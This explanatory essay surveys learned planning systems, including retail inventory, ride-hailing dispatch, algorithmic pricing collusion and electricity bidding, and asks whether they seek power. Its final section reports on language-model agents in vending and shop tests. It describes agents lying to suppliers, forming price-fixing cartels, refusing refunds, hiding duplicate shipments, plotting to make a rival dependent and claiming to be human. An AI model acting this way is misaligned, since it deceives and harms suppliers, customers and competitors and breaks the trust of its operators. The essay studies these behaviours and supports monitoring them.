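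This planner needs a long horizon to work. Suppose it spends 60 dollars now on ten of the 6-dollar items, which arrive in two weeks. If γ is 0.99 and all ten sell on arrival, the 200 dollars of sales count as 196, so the order is worth placing. A program that counted only the current week would include the cost but none of the sales, so it would never order anything. With the same γ, a dollar of profit a year away still counts for 59 cents.

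Trial and error with real stock would be expensive, so Madeka and colleagues built a simulator from Amazon's past data. It replays what happened to a product week by week (demand, prices, costs) and recalculates how much stock there would have been if the program had placed different orders. This works only if the orders don't change anything else in the record. The team assumes this, partly because a large retailer often sets prices to match its competitors'.

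Past sales understate demand when a product was out of stock, so the team estimated the missing demand from page views. For example, if 150 people viewed a product while it was available and 15 bought it, the simulator adds an estimated 5 purchases for 50 people who viewed it while it was out of stock.

The team compared several ways of training the network. The most successful relied on the simulator being a chain of simple arithmetic, which lets software calculate how a small change to each number inside the network would alter the total profit of a simulated run. The software then nudges every number in the profitable direction. In a test on 19 weeks of data not used in training, the network trained this way earned 79 per cent of what a planner with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned, compared with 65 per cent for a standard formula based on the critical ratio.

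The team then ran a real trial with 10,000 products over 26 weeks, randomly assigning some to the learned program and leaving the others to the existing system. The learned program held about 12 per cent less stock, with a margin of error of 6 points, and revenue did not differ by a statistically significant amount. So the planner that was better at planning for the long run acquired fewer resources. It could time its orders more accurately and needed less spare stock in case its guesses were wrong.

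The simulated suppliers always sent the full order in one delivery, although the delivery time varied. Real suppliers may split an order into several shipments or send less than the retailer asked for, and Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) included both possibilities in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*. How a planner models short deliveries affects how much it orders. If the model assumes that suppliers send 75 per cent of any order, a planner aiming for 75 units will order 100. Andaz and colleagues instead assume that each supplier has a certain amount available and will fill any order up to that amount, so the planner gains nothing by inflating its order. They report that the resulting program beat traditional systems in a real-world trial.

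Amazon's researchers have since extended the approach to perishable goods, to choosing between two suppliers, and to deciding jointly what to buy and what to remove (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, 2025). The early programs chose one quantity per product for a whole country, according to *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025), and newer proposals also cover where the stock should go. One of these, *Proximal Residual Value Functions for Consistent Planning and Real-Time Execution* (2026), uses a learned estimate of what stock is worth in each warehouse to guide the transfers.

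### Alibaba's version

The largest deployment described publicly in detail is at the Chinese company Alibaba. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that by October 2025 a learned program managed restocking for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall shopping site, which comes to more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Each combination typically comes up for a decision every four or seven days, so the program makes well over 100,000 decisions a day, too many for buyers to consider individually.

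Unlike Amazon's program, this one minimises a weighted mix of how often products run out and how long stock sits in the warehouse. In one round of training, cutting the share of days with a stock-out by 1 percentage point counted as much as keeping stock for about two fewer days. Managers set these priorities in the company's operating system, which turns them into the program's weights.

Networks that output an order directly were hard to train and sometimes made obvious mistakes, such as ordering a lot when the warehouse was already full. Alibaba therefore had the network output a target stock level, and the program subtracts the stock in hand or on the way to get the order. With a target of 70 and 25 units in hand or on the way, it orders 45. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that operators can interpret a policy in this form. The form doesn't limit what the program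 can order, though, because the target can depend on current stock, so the network could in principle learn to undo the subtraction.

In April 2025, the program took over all of Alibaba's imported products and 87 per cent of its domestic ones. On average, imports spent one day less in the warehouse and domestic products two days less, and products were out of stock about as often as before. Alibaba got these figures by simulating what the old software would have done that month, which is weaker evidence than Amazon's random assignment. An earlier pilot had cut warehouse time by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked products with a lot of room for improvement.

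### Matching drivers to riders

Ride-hailing companies can influence where drivers will be later, though they can't buy drivers as a shop buys goods. The simplest way to handle a request is to send the nearest free driver. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) shows why this works badly at Lyft, an American ride-hailing company. Suppose driver A is three minutes from rider 1 and ten from rider 2, and driver B is two minutes from rider 1 and five from rider 2. If rider 1 asks first and gets B, the pickups take a total of 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. If the company waits a moment and matches both riders together, it can send A to rider 1 and B to rider 2, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

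Lyft and the Chinese company DiDi both collect requests for a few seconds and then solve for the best set of matches. In the late 2010s, DiDi began to include what happens after the trip. Qin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the program divides each city into hexagons and the day into short intervals. From records of past trips, it learns a value for each hexagon and interval: how much a driver there can expect to earn by the end of the day. Leaving out discounting, the score for a match is

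fare + value at the destination on arrival − value at the driver's present place and time

Suppose a driver in a suburb at 8 a.m. can expect to earn 100 dollars by the end of the day. One rider wants a 40-dollar trip to a village, where the driver could expect to earn another 70. A second wants a 30-dollar trip to the city centre, where the driver could expect to earn another 95. The village trip scores 40 + 70 − 100 = 10, and the trip to the centre scores 30 + 95 − 100 = 25. The program picks the trip to the centre because the driver's higher expected earnings afterwards outweigh the lower fare.

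The learned model only scores the possible matches, and a conventional optimizer picks the set with the highest total. According to *RideGym* (2026), many later systems have adopted this design. DiDi's values drop to zero at the end of the day, so the program gives no weight to where drivers are at midnight, just as the pump program left the village tank empty after the third hour.

DiDi deployed the method in more than 20 large Chinese cities. A later version, which estimates the values with a neural network, raised driver income and the shares of requests answered and completed by 0.5 to 2 per cent in tests. DiDi handles tens of millions of requests a day, so Qin and colleagues estimate that this could mean hundreds of thousands of extra orders. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor that became DiDi's main dispatcher in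 a large market outside China. It raised driver income by 1.3 per cent in tests, and a statistical analysis after the full launch found improvements of up to 5.3 per cent on major measures.

Lyft's program continuously updates its estimates of how much a driver will earn from a given place and time. Suppose it estimates that a driver in Oakland at 7 a.m. will earn $225 in the coming hours. The driver takes a $45 trip to San Francisco, where the estimate is $200. The total is $245, or $20 more than expected, so the program raises the Oakland estimate by a fraction of the difference, say to $227. In Miami, the estimates rose automatically around New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce. Lyft chose a simple sum of factors over a neural network because it wanted to be able to understand such a critical system. Even so, an early version missed some complexities of the business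 and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases.

Lyft tested the program for a month in 2021 by switching it on and off in every region. Lyft reported that requests that found no driver fell by 13 per cent and cancellations by 3 per cent, and it estimated the extra revenue at more than 30 million dollars a year.

### Spare drivers

Azagirre and colleagues give the example of an airport that is short of drivers. The program can help by quickly matching riders who are going to the airport, since their drivers will then be free there. The arithmetic resembles the shop's. Suppose the airport will have from 0 to 10 requests next hour, with each number equally likely. A driver there earns 40 dollars with a trip and nothing without one, while any driver who stays in town earns 12 dollars. The seventh driver gets a trip if there are at least seven requests, which has a 4 in 11 chance,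 so going to the airport earns that driver about 14.50 dollars on average. The eighth driver's chance is 3 in 11, for an average of about 10.90 dollars, which is less than the 12 dollars in town. The company should therefore have seven drivers at the airport, although the average number of requests is five.

Lyft's program couldn't build up a reserve as freely as the shop could. It had no budget for moving drivers, so it could send one downtown only when a rider wanted to go there.

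### Why buying stock is not power-seeking

Buying stock would be power-seeking only if the designers had not intended it. The shop's program buys 70 units because its owners set it to maximise profit, and a good human buyer would do the same. The goods belong to the company, which can sell them or stop the orders at any time.

Fixed budgets are a weaker part of the explanation than they might seem. Madeka and colleagues' general version of the problem includes limits on money, storage space and units, but their simulation had no limit on order size. The cost of purchases in the objective kept them down instead. The program's output was more tightly restricted, since it could only be a quantity of a known product. In the version that Andaz and colleagues describe, a separate step then adjusts the order to the supplier's minimum or pack size.

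Choosing stock quantities or matching drivers with riders doesn't affect whether people can oversee the program. In DiDi's tests, engineers alternated between the learned planner and a competing program every three hours. The learned planner's values count a driver's earnings until the end of the day, whichever program arranges the trips, so it would put drivers in good positions for the other program's turn just as it would for its own.

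The verdict would change if a program bought things for a reason other than selling them. Suppose a company cuts next quarter's budget by every dollar the program leaves unspent, and each dollar of budget earns 1.20 dollars of profit. A planner that modelled this rule could profit by spending a dollar on goods it expected to throw away, because that would protect a dollar of its budget. It would only need to place larger orders, and its designers would not have intended the waste. Auditors could look for such buying by comparing orders with what the prices justify. If the prices justified 70 of the perishable items and the program bought 95, the extra 25 would need an explanation.

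Amazon's program could not have learned this trick in its simulator, because the replay treats everything except stock as fixed and no order could increase the budget. Lyft's program learns from live results, so its values can reflect how its own decisions affect the city, which makes its clean record more informative. The verdict would also change if a planner could open new accounts, negotiate with suppliers or influence the reports that managers use to judge it. Language models that manage stock can do some of these things.

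### The four questions

Amazon's program maximises discounted profit with no fixed end date. Alibaba's is trained on 90-day stretches, DiDi's optimises over the rest of the day, and Lyft's over the next several hours. Amazon's case is the strongest evidence so far that a planner can be harmless without a short horizon.

The retail programs choose order quantities, and the ride-hailing programs choose which driver to offer to which rider. These choices include getting more of something useful, which none of the earlier planners could do as directly.

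Suppliers and drivers carry out the plans. DiDi's drivers may refuse a trip but seldom do, because the company gives them incentives to accept. Matches go out every few seconds, too quickly for staff to approve each one.

The models contain demand, prices, stock in transit, and the earnings a driver can expect at each place and time. They represent the future value of resources, as the pump's model did in a small way with its tank. They don't represent the managers who set the weights or the engineers who ran the tests. A driver's value depends on place, time and local conditions, not on which program is in control.

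## Pricing and bidding programs that learned to keep prices high

Amazon's stock planner takes prices as given. Other programs set the price, and when competing sellers use them, each program's choices change what the others earn. Even fixed rules can interact badly. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the Australian Energy Market Commission, describes two Amazon sellers of the same textbook. One set its price at 1.27 times its competitors' average, and the other at 0.9983 times the lowest rival price. Each round raised the price by about 27 per cent, and in 2011 it reached 23 million dollars.

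Those rules mostly hurt the sellers, because nobody pays 23 million dollars for a textbook. Programs that learn from their own profits can settle on prices that customers will pay. The worry is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

The best-known experiment is a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 dollar each to make. In every period, both pick a price at the same moment from a list of 15, between 1.43 and 1.97 dollars. The cheaper product sells more, but some buyers stay with the dearer one and some buy neither. With 1,000 potential buyers, the model's demand formula gives these results:

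| Prices | Seller 1 sells | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 (competitive) | 471 | $223 | $223 |
| Both charge $1.93 (monopoly) | 365 | $337 | $337 |
| Seller 1 charges $1.66, seller 2 charges $1.93 | 624 | $412 | $200 |

The two earn most if both charge 1.93 dollars, but each could earn more for one period by undercutting the other. If both charge 1.47 dollars, neither can earn more by changing its price alone.

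Each seller's program uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with one row for each pair of prices the sellers might have charged in the last period (225 rows) and one column for each price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. In the main version, the program updates a cell after using it:

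new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

The 0.95 is a discount factor like the one in Amazon's program. Suppose both programs earn 320 dollars a period. Earning that forever is worth 320/0.05 = 6,400 dollars. One program now tries undercutting, and its cell for that move also holds 6,400. The program earns 412 dollars, but the rival is about to cut its own price, so the best estimate in the next row is only 6,100, or 0.95 × 6,100 = 5,795 after discounting. The new estimate for undercutting is 0.85 × 6,400 + 0.15 × (412 + 5,795) = 6,371 dollars, slightly less than the estimate for leaving the price alone.

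The programs pick prices at random at first and experiment less over time. Nobody tells them to cooperate, and they can't exchange messages. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. The programs ended up earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make above the competitive level. In the main version the figure was 85 per cent, or about 320 dollars in the example. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

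The team then forced one program to undercut for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutting seller's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the team made a dollar next period count as only 35 cents, the extra profit dropped to 16 per cent, of which up to 12 points could come from the gaps between the prices on the list. Programs with no memory of past prices also priced close to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude and to punish a seller that undercut.

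### Is the punishment real?

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is eight years if they change prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues respond to the slow learning by arguing that profits start to rise much earlier, that companies could train programs in simulation first, and that other algorithms learn faster. Their own results weaken the simulation argument. When they paired programs that had trained with different partners, the extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that was still tens of thousands of periods, and every 10,000 five-minute periods take five weeks.

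The result also depends on design. It held with a list of 100 prices (70 per cent) and with random swings in demand (70 to 80 per cent), but fell below 60 per cent when a competitor kept entering and leaving the market. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude, and notes that there is no evidence that real companies widely use Q-learning for pricing.

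The most damaging challenge is to the claim that the programs punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and got the same high prices and the same reaction to undercutting. They then stopped the programs from learning and tested them further. A forced price rise, which helps the rival, also made the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same level from every possible starting point, so they would have returned to it after any disturbance.

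They also calculated the best way to exploit each frozen partner. A single undercut of the kind Calvano and colleagues tested was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best sequence of prices raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. The programs could have earned more by deviating from their usual prices, but had not learned how. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million steps with regular restarts, and only five pairs under the original procedure.

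Calvano and colleagues can reasonably reply that the high prices fade when the programs become short-sighted, which a failure to experiment would not obviously explain. But *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes algorithms that reach high prices without storing enough information to threaten rivals.

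If the punishment is real, the programs have learned to influence what a rival will do later, which is a limited form of strategic behaviour. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, prices stay high because the programs plan badly, and a better planner would have undercut its rival. The evidence now favours the second explanation for these programs but doesn't rule out the first for others.

### Petrol stations in Germany

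*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The team therefore looked for the moment when a station's pricing suddenly began to resemble an algorithm's. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became available.

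A station might buy the software for reasons that also affect its profit, such as a new competitor nearby, so comparing adopters with other stations would not be enough to measure the software's effect. The team therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which influence whether a station gets the software but should have little to do with local conditions.

Assad and colleagues report in their 2020 version that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both adopted. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations whose rival had not adopted. The pattern suggests that the gain came from weaker competition. The AEMC paper quotes that version's estimates of the increase, which were 9 per cent on average and 29 per cent where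 two stations had a postcode to themselves. A 29 per cent increase would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to a little over 10.

The study can't show how the software set prices. The software may have learned to keep prices high, as in the simulation, or it may have followed simple rules that responded to a rival so quickly that undercutting was no longer worthwhile. The adoption dates are estimates, and the method fails if headquarters changed something else that affected margins at the same time. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say only that adoption "may have softened competition".

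### Bidding for power

Electricity markets seem well suited to tacit collusion. Every megawatt-hour is the same, customers hardly react to wholesale prices, and the same few companies bid against each other every few minutes. The AEMC paper calculates that the ten largest companies produced nearly 80 per cent of the power in Australia's main market in 2023, and notes that the market operator publishes a great deal of information about what participants are doing.

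Here, learning programs choose the offers that the grid operator's dispatch software takes as input. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four generators on a small network. Each used reinforcement learning to choose one number, which set how steeply its asking price climbed above its true cost as its output rose. Asking too much for capacity is a way of withholding it, because the software uses more expensive offers last. The generators learned over 100,000 rounds in 18 versions of the market, with different demand, costs and line limits.

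Prices rose well above cost, mainly where line limits mattered, but that alone does not show collusion. In the earlier example of the town with two stations, the line limit meant that station B had to supply 40 MW whatever it charged. If B asked for 500 dollars per MWh instead of its cost of 50, it would make a profit of 18,000 dollars an hour without coordinating with A.

The team ran three further tests on three of the 18 markets. They forced one generator to compete hard and watched how the others responded. They retrained the programs with almost no memory or foresight. They also let each generator in turn take the best short-term profit, to see whether everyone ended up worse off. Two markets, both with low demand, met all three tests for collusion. The third met none, and its high prices came from the line limits.

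Removing the programs' memory and foresight did not consistently lower bids, even in the two suspicious markets. The programs stopped punishing the generator that competed, but much of the excess price remained. A short horizon can therefore stop programs from colluding and still leave a seller with plenty of market power.

The team chose the most suspicious markets to test, so the two-out-of-three result doesn't show how common collusion would be. During training, the part of the software that scored each generator's choices also had access to joint market information that real competitors would not share, but the trained programs bid separately.

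The Australian Energy Regulator's bulletin *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026) reports that software makes the vast majority of revised offers from batteries and renewable plants. The regulator's definition of automated bidding includes programs that follow preset rules, so most of this software may not be learning anything. The regulator considers a system riskier if offers go straight to the market operator without the owner being able to check or adjust them. Owners remain responsible for whatever their software submits, and suppliers can be liable too. The bulletin has no legal force.

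Regulators haven't shown that this software colludes. RenewEconomy, reporting on the AEMC paper, found no overt evidence of collusion but noted that batteries already have market power. When large batteries set the price, it averaged 478 Australian dollars per MWh in one June quarter, up from 245 a year earlier, according to market operator figures cited by PYMNTS. Scarcity and fuel costs could explain some of that increase. RenewEconomy's *Bad for consumers* reports that half-hourly prices passed 5,000 dollars 54 times in another quarter, and that the regulator warned some revised offers might be making the market less efficient without technically breaking the rules.

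Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) argues that bidding systems merely carry out a strategy that people set, often with a trader changing a setting and the algorithm submitting the new offer. Fluence sells bidding software and opposed a proposal that companies disclose which offers came from a program. Its description is still plausible, and where it is accurate, a trader who wants higher prices is a simpler explanation for them than a program that learned to raise them.

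### RealPage and shared software

Sellers can also coordinate by using the same pricing software. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued it, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and that RealPage and its customers had agreed to align their pricing. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the products also contained rules called guardrails, which overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up.

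Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models only on data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. It can't make it harder for landlords to reject a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. WSOC-TV reported that a judge approved the deal in May 2026, though North Carolina's own case continues.

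The case rests on agreements between companies and on the data they shared, both of which competition law already covers. If two programs learned separately to keep prices high, there would be no agreement to find. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead demand the programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which isn't possible with human managers.

### Power over customers and power over overseers

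There is a serious case for calling this power-seeking. The programs gain influence over prices and bring in money at customers' expense, and nobody asked them to collude. Carlsmith's list of warning signs includes colluding with other AI systems. The programs can also make it unprofitable for an owner to correct them. Suppose one program's owner decides the price is unfair and lowers it by hand. In the simulation, the rival's program lowers its price too, the owner loses money, and going back to the old price restores the profit.

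But that pressure comes from the rival's price, and a human competitor could apply it just as well. The owner can still lower the price or delete the program. The programs gain only through the one action their designers gave them. They don't acquire new accounts or markets, and the profit goes to the owner, so they have no money to spend.

The designers' intentions are also less clear than they seem. The owner asked for profit, and the program made it. An owner who wanted to obey the spirit of competition law might still call the result misaligned, while another would be delighted. Customers would object to the high prices, but they never controlled the program.

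On balance, these programs can have market power without seeking power in Carlsmith's sense. Market power is power over customers, while his concern is with systems that gain power over the people meant to control them. None of the programs in these studies tried to do that. Human oversight is still weak here, because the people who can switch a program off may benefit from the high prices. Regulators then have to step in, and they see only the prices unless they demand more information.

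### The four questions

Each program maximises one seller's profit. In the main version of the simulation, a dollar 14 periods ahead counts for about 49 cents. At five minutes a period, that is a horizon of little more than an hour. This was long enough for the programs to keep prices high, but much shorter horizons mostly were not. The result supports the idea that bounded objectives matter, at least for behaviour that depends on how a rival later reacts.

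Each program picks either a price from a list or a single number that shapes its offer. These fixed options keep the programs from doing anything except pricing, but they don't limit how much harm a price can do.

The simulated programs set prices without a person's approval. Australian owners can often adjust what their software submits, and landlords who use RealPage can reject its recommendations. Requiring a person's approval would help customers only if that person wanted lower prices.

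A Q-learning program's model is its table of recent prices and expected profits. The table reflects a rival's reactions but doesn't describe the rival, and it has no entry for the owner or the regulator. If the owner changed the price by hand, the rival's program would register only a new price, just as if another program had set it.

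## Language-model agents given a business or a plan to run

The pricing programs could only set prices, but a language-model agent that runs a shop can also write to the shop next door and suggest a price for both. Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage, then trained further to follow instructions. An agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly, shows it the results of its last step, and lets it use tools such as email or a web browser. Since 2025, companies have given agents some of the jobs that optimization planners do, including buying stock, setting prices and planning routes.

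### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, the founders of the AI-agent testing start-up Andon Labs, built a simulated vending-machine business to test whether language models could keep a simple job going for months. The agent starts with 500 dollars and pays 2 dollars a day to keep its machine running. It can search the web, send email, check its cash balance and stock, and take notes. A second agent stands in for the people who would stock the machine, collect the cash and change the prices. The model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a short piece of text, usually less than a word), so it has to look up anything older in its notes.

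To buy stock, the agent finds a wholesaler online and emails an order. Another language model writes the wholesaler's reply, using real information about the company. A formula determines what customers buy. Suppose a can of drink costs the agent 1 dollar and sells 12 cans a day at its usual price of 2 dollars, and each 1 per cent added to that price reduces sales by 1 per cent of those 12 cans. At 2.50 dollars the machine sells 9 cans and makes a profit of 13.50 dollars a day, compared with 12 dollars a day at a price of 2 or 3 dollars. An optimization planner that had this formula would find the 2.50 price immediately. The agent never sees the formula and has to work out a good price from its sales.

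Each model ran the business five times, for up to 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2,218 dollars, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 907. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with 844. Every model failed in some runs. In its shortest run, Claude assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and announced that the business was closing. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

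Backlund and Petersson chose a business partly because many scenarios of dangerous AI depend on a system acquiring money. The agent in the simulation is told to make money, so any evidence of power-seeking has to come from how it got the money. A large balance is not a sign of power-seeking, just as a full shelf was not one at Amazon.

### Cartels, invented quotes and refused refunds

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries come late, and customers write to demand refunds. According to the instructions, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year". In a variant called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other, but each is scored separately.

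Reports of misconduct began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. BusinessDay reports that the model was told to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. According to Claude World, a website that quotes Andon Labs' account, the model got a 40 per cent discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it was also buying from others. At the end of the year, it listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how, in the Arena, the model organised a price-fixing cartel that raised bottled water to 3 dollars, and how it steered rivals towards expensive suppliers.

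Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved in much the same way. Opus 4.8, which followed in May, still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs saw none of the other misconduct, according to its post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. According to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, Anthropic had used Andon Labs' findings to adjust the model's training.

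The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June, quotes the model's reasoning about a competitor, which included a plan for "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces and paid its Arena customers $8.54 in refunds. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

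The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. All three models lied to suppliers by this standard. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. None of the three colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times.

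| Model (2026) | Average final balance | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None reported | None |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None reported | None reported |

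The averages cover five or six runs per model. The model with the highest score never lied, so the averages don't show that dishonesty increases earnings. Honesty also doesn't seem to be why Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 used so much text for reasoning that it had to condense its memory more often and forgot more.

### How much a simulated lie proves

Nobody lost money in these simulations, and the suppliers were other language models. A person who bluffs at cards isn't necessarily dishonest at work, and a model that recognises a test may treat it as a game. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News that recent models have "a pretty good grasp on what's going on", according to Futurism. But an agent that deceives whenever it judges the situation to be a game would also deceive in a real situation that it mistook for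 one.

The figures also come from one company. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its scores from Andon Labs' own leaderboard. Andon Labs has worked with Anthropic and now has a product to promote. Pion, launched on 14 September 2026, lets agents run real companies with access to email, telephones and bank accounts. Other groups have built similar tests, including the simulated supermarkets and online shops listed in *AutoVend* (2026). *AutoVend* also warns that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded, which is a good reason to rely more on the emails and reasoning that Andon Labs quotes than on the rankings.

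Andon Labs calls the plan to make a competitor dependent "power-seeking". The label fits better here than it did for the pricing programs, because the model wrote that controlling a rival's supplies would help its later profits. That is the reasoning behind an instrumental goal, and nobody had told the model to acquire that control. But the plan targeted another shopkeeper, so, like market power, it wouldn't give the agent control over the people responsible for it.

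### Real shops

Agents given real businesses to run have had a different set of problems. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the agent Claudius and the experiment Project Vend. Claudius's instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit from products bought from wholesalers, not to let its balance fall below zero, and not to order much more than would fit. It could search the web and keep notes, and it talked to customers through the company's messaging system. People restocked the shelves.

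Claudius found suppliers quickly, including two for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but it lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius.

Anthropic's follow-up to *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, covers a second phase with newer models, customer-tracking software and more machines, including ones in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. The Decoder noted that the agent was still open to manipulation and made legal errors. The Wall Street Journal tried a similar kiosk in its offices the same month, with $1,000 and a second agent as chief executive. The business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

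The largest test so far is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. An agent called Luna, built on Claude models, received $100,000, internet access, a company credit card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna chose the goods, advertised jobs, interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, and arranged a security system. It told at least one applicant that it was an AI, though apparently not all.

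Luna was a lenient manager. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and for months did nothing about an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. After Andon Labs eventually prompted it to look up its policies, Luna recommended dismissing the employee. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In July, Luna was running on Fable 5, the model that had planned to make a rival dependent in the simulation. When an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna logged the incident as "no issue".

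By September the shop had a little over 60,000 dollars left and had taken in about 20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The agent, Luna, set a price of 48 dollars for a book that normally sells for 25. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

The contrast between Fable 5's two jobs shows how much an agent's conduct can depend on its setting, but it doesn't show which part of the setting matters. The shop has no rival agents to form a cartel with. Luna's employees are legally employed by Andon Labs, a monitoring program compares Luna's actions with its instructions, and staff can intervene. The agent may also treat real people differently from simulated ones. Whatever the reason, Andon Labs' monitoring was justified. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists power-seeking and deception among the behaviors the company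 was already looking for on seven real vending machines.

### A rover route and a warehouse rule

Engineers have also used general-purpose models for planning without giving them so much freedom. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Claude had planned. A radio signal takes many minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover live. Human drivers normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover steers around smaller obstacles between them.

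Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers at JPL, which runs the rover, gave Claude the data and experience they had gathered over years of driving. Claude examined images taken from orbit, built a path out of ten-metre segments, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables before they sent anything to Mars.

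Anthropic reports that the rover's drivers made minor changes to Claude's routes, so NASA's description of them as planned "without the input of human route planners" is true only of the draft. One change was in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, which showed up better in ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen. A mistake there could have been serious, since the earlier rover Spirit drove into sand in 2009 and never got out. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. NASA and Anthropic both have an interest in the demonstration's success, and two drives are a small sample.

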